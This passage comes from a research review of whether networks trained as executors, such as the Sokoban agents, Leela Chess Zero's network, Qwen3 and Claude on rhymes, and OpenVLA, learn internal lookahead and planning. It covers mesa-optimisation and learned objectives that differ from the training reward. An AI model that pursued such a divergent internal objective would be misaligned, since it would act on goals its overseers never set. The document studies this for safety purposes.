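Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own optimisation. They note that its internal standard for judging routes differs from its training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The difference does little harm in Sokoban. An executor with an internal planner could similarly judge routes by a standard that only roughly matches the reward for its subgoals.

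Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its route. They did find path channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained separately, so the mechanism is not unique to one training run.

### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved copies of their agent throughout the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Extra time before the first move brought little reliable benefit in copies where the probes could not yet decode the arrows well. The benefit grew as the arrows became easier to decode. This is a correlation, but it fits the results of editing the arrows directly.

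The competition between routes also appears early. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2025, the connections between directions started close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, they had formed a pattern of mutual inhibition, which then only grew stronger. Guez and colleagues' DRC solved 80 per cent of new levels after 20 million steps. These were separate training runs, but they suggest that the agent becomes competent and starts planning at around the same stage, so stopping training early might not produce a good player that doesn't plan.

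### How far this applies to executors

The Sokoban agent trained on whole puzzles, with the largest reward for placing every box, and no planner divided the work for it, so it is not an executor. A planner would take over part of that work. In the corridor level, the planner could issue "first box down", then "second box to the far target", and finally "first box to the near target". The executor would not have to learn that the obvious first push blocks the corridor. If the planner issued "first box to the near target" first, an executor rewarded only for that subgoal would have no incentive to keep the corridor clear.

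The last of these subgoals still takes twelve moves. The agent has to leave the corridor, go round the first box, push it up from below, and then push it right. If it walks straight down on leaving the corridor, it pushes the box into a corner and cannot recover it. An executor that faces tasks like this on thousands of unfamiliar floors has much the same reason to plan as the Sokoban agent, only over a shorter distance. An executor that always works in one building could store its routes instead. If every subgoal were a single push with the agent already in position, the executor would have nothing to plan.

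The DRC's design also makes it easy for training to produce spreading routes, because its memory matches the board square by square, its weights link neighbouring squares, and it computes for several ticks before each move. The Worker in FeUdal Networks has a memory without this layout, and the most similar network that Guez and colleagues tested did not benefit from extra time to compute.

Bush and colleagues found that a DRC with nine layers and only one tick per move still represented its plans as arrows, and that it solved 5.3 per cent more medium levels when given extra time. They also found preliminary evidence of planning in a 24-block ResNet, which has no memory. The routes it planned for the boxes became clearer over roughly the first ten blocks, and the path it planned for itself became clearer over the first sixteen. A network like this can fit its planning into a single pass,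 so removing an executor's memory would not necessarily stop it from planning.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on a small version of *Pac-Man*, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for the agent's path over the rest of the game detected little, but probes limited to the next 16 steps detected connected paths, which often led to a nearby pill or to a ghost that the agent could eat. These results are also preliminary. They come closest to an executor's situation because the paths end at something like a subgoal, although the agent still chose its own destinations. The researchers leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan outside a grid environment.

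### The missing test

None of these studies examines an executor that receives subgoals from a planner. Solving a maze is a somewhat similar task, since reaching an exit resembles reaching a doorway. However, Taufeeque and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in 2025, say that the maze studies identified what networks represent but did not analyse the algorithm they had learned.

A direct test could use Sokoban and the DRC again. A simple program with a solution to each level would act as the planner, giving the executor one subgoal at a time, each an instruction to move a certain box to a certain square. The executor would observe the board and the current subgoal, earn a reward only for reaching that subgoal, and then return control. Researchers would train several executors with subgoals of different lengths, from a single push to a box's entire route. For comparison, they would also train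 the same network on whole puzzles.

They would then probe for arrows on the way to the current subgoal and for arrows beyond it. The control probes would need the subgoal as well as the raw board, since the subgoal alone reveals much of where the box will go. Researchers would also have to vary the order in which the planner issues subgoals, so that the executor could not learn which one comes next. They should erase some executors' memory whenever a subgoal ends, to test whether executors carry plans from one subgoal to the next.

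Finally, the researchers would edit the arrows, block routes in the middle of a subgoal and give the executors extra time. If arrows leading to the subgoal steered an executor and changed when a wall appeared, dividing the roles would not have stopped it from planning. It would be a more serious failure if arrows beyond the subgoal influenced its moves, because the executor would be preparing for steps that the planner had not requested. If neither kind of arrow appeared when subgoals were short, the experiment would show roughly how short they must be and how many more decisions the planner would then have to make.

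## Does an external planner keep a network from learning its own lookahead?

The Sokoban agent had no planner outside its network, so any lookahead had to develop inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests that building a search algorithm around a network might reduce the benefit of learning to search internally. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is useful for examining this argument because it combines a neural network with an external search, and several groups have studied the network on its own.

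### When would a network learn to search?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible network weights. When it produces a network that is also an optimiser, this is called *learned optimisation*, or mesa-optimisation.

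Learned planning is a concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" partly because the network's objective can differ from the one used in training. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to find routes to doors or routes to red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way.

Training can store good behaviour in the weights as ready-made rules, or it can produce a network that works out what to do each time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It spends f(x) bits on making the network able to search, which then contributes x bits in every situation. It divides the rest among the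 situations as stored rules. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best amount of internal search then depends on how varied the task is:

| Situations (N) | Bits from stored rules | Bits from internal search (x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Internal search hardly matters with 10 situations, but with 200, training would have to spread the stored rules so thinly that the best network relies on search alone. Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

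They propose other conditions, all on theoretical grounds. The table compares the main ones with Leela's network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

| Condition | Expected effect on learned search | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, branching task | Favours it | Yes: chess has a vast number of positions |
| Complex behaviour that a short search procedure could replace | Favours it | Yes |
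| Other optimisers to predict, such as people | Favours it | Yes: it learns to predict the results of a search |
| Large network | Favours it | About 100 million weights |
| Memory for intermediate results | Favours it | No: it starts afresh at each position |
| Little computing time per decision | Discourages it | Yes: one pass |
| Explicit search around the network | Discourages it | Yes |

A lookup table can never be a learned optimiser, however long it is trained. Gradual improvements during training must also be able to produce a network that searches, which may be difficult if a partial search algorithm performs no better than none.

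The toy model alone does not support the argument about explicit search. If a search outside the network adds 30 bits in every situation, every total in the first table rises by 30, but the best value of x stays the same. The external search reduces the benefit of internal search only if extra optimisation is worth less to a system that already has a lot of it. That is plausible for a robot that already takes the shortest route to a doorway, but less so for chess, where an engine can nearly always gain by playing better.

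### How Leela's search works

Leela's network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value predicts whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The engine uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations. As Sandmann and colleagues describe it, the search repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches one that the network has not yet evaluated.
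2. The network evaluates that position once.
3. The search passes the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. The value changes sign at each turn, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The score in the first step is

Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found below the move so far, P is the move's probability under the policy, N is its number of visits, and T is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The number c sets how strongly the search favours moves with a high probability under the policy but few visits.

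Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a probability of 0.8 and a sacrifice 0.2, and c is 1. After 25 visits, 20 have gone to the quiet move, which averages 0.1, and 5 to the sacrifice, which averages 0.3. The quiet move scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 5/21, or about 0.29. The sacrifice scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 5/6, or about 0.47, so it gets the next visit. If the averages stay the same, the sacrifice will get about 66 of the first 100 visits.

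Those shares then become the training target for the policy. The network gave the sacrifice 20 per cent, and training moves that figure towards 66. The improved network guides later searches, which produce better targets. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, which Leela takes from the earlier program AlphaZero, and notes that it typically requires hundreds of network evaluations for each position.

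### Learning to predict a search

The network has to predict in one pass what the search found with hundreds of passes. Stored patterns may be enough for many positions. In others, the result depends on events several moves later, and the network may predict it best by working out part of the same line of play. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that a network that predicts human behaviour may need a process resembling human judgement, because people often act as optimisers. Their paper therefore gives reasons to expect both less and more internal search in a network like Leela's.

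Imitation does not have to work this way. In the comments on Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of the paper, one reader argued that a very large bundle of rules of thumb could play chess well. The reader suspected that even if a network did perform something like a tree search, a larger one with the same training might not. A co-author replied that AlphaZero's policy network probably did some search already, and would have to do more to match the complete system.

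How Leela's network was trained determines which argument it can be used to test. Jenner and colleagues studied a version called T82, which learned by supervised learning from searches guided by an earlier network, not from its own searches. Training adjusted its policy to match each move's share of the search visits and its value output to match the game results. The original network also received earlier positions from the game, so Jenner and colleagues then fine-tuned it to work from the current position alone.

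During this training, the search could not make up for a poor prediction, because the network's own output was compared with the target. The search corrects the network only when Leela plays, and by then the weights are fixed. T82 is therefore a direct test of whether imitating a search can produce lookahead, but a weaker test of whether an external search makes lookahead inside the network unnecessary. A direct test of the second question would have to score the combined system's moves during training, so that a network could do well while the external search did the lookahead.

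### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. The network sees only the starting position and must choose the knight's move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a smaller, weaker network did not. This selection was meant to exclude positions that simple rules could solve, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. It also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The evidence of lookahead was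 weaker in the other 17 per cent.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This let the researchers apply activation patching one square at a time. They copied in activations from a slightly altered position. The alteration strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.

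In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers, g6, where the knight would land. The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the change or in these two moves had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

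The next question was how information about the third move reaches the first. Transformers move information between positions through *attention heads*. One head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. It has 4,096 possible connections, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the connection between those two squares had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Cutting the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

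Other heads seem to work out what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination square, except to the rook's starting square. In 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

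These interventions add causal evidence to the probe results described earlier. The network represents a later move, processes some of its consequences and uses the result to choose the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not find that the square of the opponent's reply was similarly important, and were unsure why. The replies in these puzzles may have been obvious.

### Longer lines and alternatives

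Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead, to the fifth and seventh moves (the seventh is the player's fourth turn). Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move was much weaker. Probes still predicted its square better than probes on a random network did, but Cruz concludes that looking that far ahead is near the limit of what the network can do.

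The mechanism varied with the type of position. Head L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. It seemed to respond to this pattern whether the pattern began at the first move or later in the line, so part of the mechanism is reusable at different distances. Another head, L12H17, was more active in positions that did not lead to checkmate, and in some types of puzzle no single head mattered much.

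Cruz also tested whether the network takes account of more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. Information about where one line leads therefore affects the choice between the two.

This goes beyond lookahead along a single line and comes close to internal planning. But the network might just recognise two familiar tactical patterns and favour the stronger one, and Cruz acknowledges that he cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. No one in these studies has found an explicit objective that the network uses to rank lines of play. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser requires such an objective, so the evidence does not establish that Leela's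 network is one.

### Where the network and the search disagree

Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, in which a preference for safe play overrode the winning move, also show how well the network imitates the search it was trained to match. The researchers ran that search on each puzzle to check whether it also favoured safer moves, in which case rejecting the winning move could have been correct imitation. On average, the winning move received 93.1 per cent of the search's visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. A perfect imitation of the search would have solved nearly all of them.

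In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the moves preferred by the network's second-last layer matched the search better than its final output did. Positions like these probably never occurred in training. The network's preference for safety presumably helps it predict the search in ordinary games, but also carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice is correct. Imitating a search thus produced both lookahead and stored habits.

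Lookahead still appears to contribute in these positions. In puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the second-last layer ranked the winning move first, cutting the single connection in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of cases.

They also had the network play the moves each layer preferred, without any search. Its rating rose quickly in the early layers and then slowly, reaching 1,117 after layer 11. Over the last three layers, which include head L12H12, it rose to 2,268. This late gain is consistent with lookahead playing a role, but those layers do many other things, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from lookahead.

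When the complete engine plays, its search usually corrects these mistakes if it has enough time. The correction takes more search because the final layer gives the winning move a low starting probability. The final layer helps on puzzles that the network already solves. Someone who tested only the complete engine could see it play the right move and miss both the lookahead inside the network and the network's failure to act on it.

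### Does a search make a better network unnecessary?

In chess, an external search does not remove the incentive to improve a network, because a better network still improves the complete system. Monroe and colleagues trained a new transformer, Leela-CF, on games from an earlier network whose search visited 600 positions for each move, and compared it with an older network of similar size but different architecture. Playing the move it ranked highest, without any search, Leela-CF earned a rating of 2,374, against 2,096 for the older network. Inside the complete engine, Leela-CF still added more than 100 points.

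Developers therefore have a reason to strengthen a network that already has a powerful search around it. Training also favors a stronger network, because every improvement in predicting the search lowers the network's error. But Monroe and colleagues did not measure lookahead, so the new network may have improved mainly by storing better judgements about positions.

They also found that networks learned to play about equally well from games produced by two different types of network, and concluded that the strength of the search being imitated matters far more than the type of network that guided it. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports a related result. Of two networks with the same architecture, the one improved by reinforcement learning was considerably better at the hardest puzzles when its policy chose moves without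 search.

Imitation can also work with a different kind of search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. Without explicit search, the resulting player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Monroe and colleagues' ratings come from matches between programs, so they are not directly comparable. "Amortized" here means that the planning is done in advance, during training, so the title describes something close to cached planning. Jenner and colleagues think such a network may also have learned to look ahead, since it resembles Leela's in architecture and strength. Its rating alone cannot show whether it did, because strong play would be expected from either cached planning or learned lookahead.

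### From chess to executors

Leela shows that a network can learn lookahead even when its designers intend it to run inside an external search. None of these studies trained a matching network without a search, so they do not show whether the search increased or reduced lookahead. Imitating a search is not the only possible cause of lookahead, since the Sokoban agent learned to form routes with no search to imitate.

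To separate the effects, researchers could train the same chess network in three ways. One copy would learn to predict the results of a search, as Leela's does. Another would learn from wins and losses while playing without a search. A third would also learn from wins and losses, but a fixed search would use its outputs to choose every move. If the third network looked less far ahead than the second, the external search would have replaced some of the lookahead the network would otherwise have learned. Comparing the first and second would show how much learning to imitate a search adds to a network's own lookahead. The researchers would have to compare networks of similar strength, since a weak network may show little lookahead simply because it has learned little.

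The result would still not transfer directly to a robot's executor. Leela's search and network are both used to choose the engine's next move, whereas a planner that issues "reach the doorway" leaves the executor to find the route.

Imitation could teach the executor to look beyond the doorway, even though a reward for reaching the doorway alone would not. If the executor learns to imitate actions that a planner chose with the whole journey in mind, those actions may depend on what comes after the doorway. SAW, which trains one policy to act as if it had received waypoints, is designed to transfer a planner's results in this way. Predicting events beyond its subgoal would help an executor reproduce such actions, even if a separate planner still issued every subgoal.

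## What do models trained on the next step represent about later steps?

Leela's network learned to match the results of a search, so its training target already contained information about later moves. Language models and many robot policies are instead trained by comparing each prediction with a single recorded step. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of one, from the text before it. A robot policy trained by imitation predicts the next action in a recorded demonstration from the observations so far. If a short training target could keep a network from representing later steps, it should do so in these models.

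But the recorded steps come from people and machines with longer-range goals. Suppose a network predicts the delivery robot's moves from recordings that don't state its destination. From the starting square, the robot will probably move up if it is heading for the doorway, and down if it is heading for a charger in the bottom left corner. A network that infers the destination from the first few moves will predict the rest more accurately, even though each prediction covers only one move.

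The transformer architecture also allows a model to prepare for later tokens. The computation at each token can use the activations at all earlier tokens, so when a transformer predicts the twentieth token badly, training also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens. Those computations can come to store information that is useful only later.

However, during next-step training a model continues from the recorded text, not from its own output. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on earlier work, point out that this reduces the pressure to plan. If the model fails to produce "an" before "accountant", the recorded text still supplies the "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure. Several of the language models researchers have examined received some kind of further training after learning to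 predict tokens, so they are not a pure test of next-step prediction.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five open models from the Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They count a model as planning only if it contains a representation that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later, beyond the next token.
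- *Backward planning:* the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it.

The second condition excludes many representations of later words. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin later. But the next word is "is" whichever city is the capital, so the representation doesn't influence the words in between.

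The main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun, so a model can reliably produce the right article only if it has already selected the noun. All five models produced "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never produced "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model produced it in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

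The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the later word. In a second task, a model is told that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Models below 14B parameters could calculate the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To find the mechanism, the researchers used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that translate part of each layer's computation into *features*. Each feature ideally responds to one concept, and most are inactive at any moment. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the model had produced the article. These features activated others that promote "an".

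The researchers then changed these features directly. Setting them to zero made the models worse at producing "an" in cases they had got right. In cases they had got wrong, multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models produce by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve performance.

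The "accountant" features must raise the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than through a direct association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, the boost hurt as often as it helped. The models might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen consider this implausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also planned, but their Spanish task, which required "el" or "la" before a noun, was less successful.

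This is good causal evidence of lookahead, though only by one word. It does not establish internal planning in the stronger sense. "Bookkeeper" would also fit the sentence and would need "a", but the experiments don't show that the model compared the two nouns.

### Ending a line with a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer distance. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the new line ended in "habit" instead. Before the experiment, they had guessed that Claude wrote its couplets word by word, without much forethought.

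They also inserted features for an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, and it often changed the earlier words in the line to fit. A line about the moon "illuminating the peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green". The representation at the line break therefore affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, as the forward and backward conditions require.

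The Qwen3 models did much less. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60 per cent with a full rhyme. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they checked whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it. They took each second line the model had written with the new rhyme boosted, and the line it had written without the boost, and removed the last word from both. They then boosted the new rhyme again and let the model finish each line. The model ended on the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written with the boost prepared for that rhyme no better than those written without it.

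The models' features suggest that they begin the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching ending cause the models to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model also had features for a specific word, such as "night", that were active just before a phrase like "in the night". Boosting such features in children's stories sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit the word, more often in larger models. But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also had wording adapted to it.

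Ma and Rui's patching results agree with this account of Qwen3, which takes its rhyme from the last word of the first line. They found that in Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move the rhyme information from that word to the line break. Patching only the path from the last word through those heads changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, close to the 63 per cent they got by replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer. They measured only whether the rhyme changed, so they showed forward planning but did not test backward planning.

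A model can also write a successful couplet without planning its ending. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers call this improvisation rather than planning.

The same small model, Gemma-2-2B, did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, it produced a comma, which left room for an instruction about how to sort. A feature for the "1" in that instruction was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its test. The model switched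 between planning and improvising from task to task, and even from one token to the next.

### Evidence for a short horizon

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion. They studied models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. At each point in the reasoning, they used probes to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. The 12 tasks ranged from counting puzzles to general knowledge. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model that they had trained on these tasks, because they thought a model trained this way would show the most planning one could expect.

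In one puzzle, the models have to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. They count through it one digit at a time. When only one digit remained, the probe's accuracy on the 7B model was 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, it was 97 per cent. The jump was almost the same for Qwen3-32B.

The other predictions were also weak. For the 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens but not for later ones. Probes could estimate the length of the reasoning well in only two tasks, where that length depends directly on the length of the question.

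On easier questions, such as common-sense ones, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer, and that the models don't prepare a precise line of reasoning in advance.

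Arghal and colleagues found a similar narrowing in the language model that steers through grids. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about it, and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. But the written reasoning made longer sequences of moves harder to read from the activations. The best probe for the next five moves used activations from before the reasoning and got all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

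### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different things as a plan. A model can choose "rabbit" as the end of a line and leave open the words before it. A probe for the exact token three places ahead would then find little, even though the model had already chosen the ending. In the digit puzzle, by contrast, the procedure is the same for every sequence, so a model can follow it perfectly without representing the result in advance. The probe's failure shows that the model hasn't already counted the digits internally, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model represents its next few steps.

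The scoring also affects how short the horizon looks. If a probe got each move right 59 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get a whole sequence of five right only about 7 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues' low figure is therefore compatible with a fair amount of information about each of the five moves, though moves in a corridor are not independent, since one often predicts the next.

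How far ahead a model represents later steps depends on the task, even under the same training. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch, some to predict only the next token and others to predict several at once. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the first output token contained about the network's state at later tokens. For sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead. In a second task, the network was given a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The information stayed high along the path in this task. On short paths, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate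 point than about the first, which would make sense if the network worked backwards from the goal.

Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one decoy that shared no points with them. When a network wrote one correct path, its early activations also contained information about the other. On short paths, networks trained to predict only the next token had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. Training on several tokens at once made no consistent difference to the planning measures. The networks seem to represent an alternative path, which is one part of internal planning. But the measurements are correlations and don't show that the networks compared the two paths before choosing.

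Ma and Rui found that how well their probes predicted later tokens also depended on the text. On ordinary prose, the probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In a couplet, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better.

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, miss information that the model has, or find its target by an indirect route. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, ran into the last two problems while looking for traces of the path that a language model did not choose. The first probe identified that path in 2 per cent of the paired cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice managed 19.5 per cent. A later analysis showed that a probe able to recognise the chosen path could sometimes find the other by elimination. After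 a redesign that prevented this, accuracy was 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Sion argues that such a failure shows only the limits of this probe, and that the model may still have the information.

An intervention can make a representation matter more than it normally does. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B ordinarily uses the rhyme information at the line break or responds to it only when someone inserts a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen chose their steering strengths for couplets by manual search, and the effect of the word-specific features was sensitive to strength. Nainani and colleagues use a stricter test for planning. Suppressing a feature must change the next token, change at least one later token and remove the planned word. They also exclude cases where the planned word already appears in the prompt or where suppression produces nonsense, so their method will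 miss some real planning.

These differences explain some of the apparent conflict between the results. The models represent particular words and structures in advance when a task depends on them, usually a short distance ahead. Nobody has shown that they plan an answer from start to finish before writing it.

### Networks that predict the next action

Networks that predict actions are closer to an executor, because their output moves something through an environment. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on recordings of expert agents that visit coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and irrelevant colours. In one version the agent moves on a grid, and in the other it controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The network learned to predict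 the next action and the next observation from the observations so far. The recordings contained no rewards and did not label subgoals such as "go to blue".

The network nevertheless represented the current subgoal. On the grid, a linear probe could identify the subgoal from the activations, and its confidence grew as the agent's moves gave more evidence. The subgoal became easier to decode up to the middle layers and remained decodable through the last layer.

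To test whether this information could control behaviour, the researchers froze the network and trained one small controller for each subgoal, using labelled recordings. At a chosen layer, the controller adjusts the activations e at every step by

e ← e + Ue

where U is a table of numbers specific to the subgoal. With the "blue" controller switched on, the frozen network moves the agent to blue. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, which leaves several later layers to turn the subgoal into individual actions.

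Kobayashi and colleagues then set tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had never occurred in training. The frozen network solved them at a high rate if the researchers switched the controllers on in the correct order. They used the true subgoal to choose the controller at every step, so all the sequencing came from outside the network, which only had to carry out each subgoal.

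They then trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to take over their role. It learned from unlabelled recordings to generate controllers and decide when to switch between them. During training it could see each whole recording, including later steps, and it identified almost perfectly when the experts had moved on to a new subgoal. Another policy, which could not see later steps, then learned by reinforcement learning to select controllers for the new tasks. It succeeded even though it was rewarded only for completing an entire sequence.

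Without this outside help, sampling the action-predicting network's actions one at a time solved the new tasks only about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve the network within a million episodes. The network repeated familiar sequences but did not explore new combinations of subgoals. A designer would want this behaviour from an executor, since the network could carry out each subgoal but depended on something else to arrange them in a new order.

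The result is limited evidence that this division of labour is safe. On familiar tasks, the network has to infer what the expert will do next, so its weights may store part of the order in which experts pursue subgoals. The researchers decoded the current subgoal but did not test whether the next one could be decoded too. They also did not examine how the network gets round the walls on the way to a colour. It could have learned rules for avoiding obstacles, or it could compare routes internally, as the Sokoban agent does.

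The separation into subgoals also depended on training the network to predict actions first and then freezing it. When the researchers instead trained it together with the metacontroller, the system usually switched once at the start and never again, and the later reinforcement learning failed.

### Probing a robot policy

Evidence from a larger robot policy is weaker. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate demonstrations, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) asked in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* whether the model's activations contain information about how the scene will change.

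They represented each scene by the numbers into which OpenVLA converts its input, averaged over the image, and trained probes to predict how this average would differ K steps later. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in these changes that a probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change. These are the best scores in each of four sets of simulated tasks, on data that the probes had not seen:

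| Steps ahead (K) | Lowest of the four sets | Highest of the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

These scores were higher than those of probes given only the representation of the current scene, in every set and at every distance. OpenVLA's layers therefore make information about later scenes easier to read than it is in the input. Results were less consistent for an early version of the model and for versions with extra training on the test tasks.

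Over one step, the arm hardly moves and most of the measured change is noise. Over 30 steps, the movement is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the table isn't evidence that OpenVLA represents later steps more clearly. The scores stopped improving beyond 30 steps and fell after about 100.

Molinari and colleagues call the information a world model, but a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues predicts the result of any given action. The probes predicted only what follows when the arm keeps carrying out its task as usual. A representation of "halfway through picking up the mug" could be enough for that, even if it contained nothing about what would happen if the arm moved left instead. The researchers used 400 episodes. They did not intervene on the activations, partly because averaging over the image made this impractical, so it is unknown whether OpenVLA uses the information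 to choose its actions.

### What grows with scale

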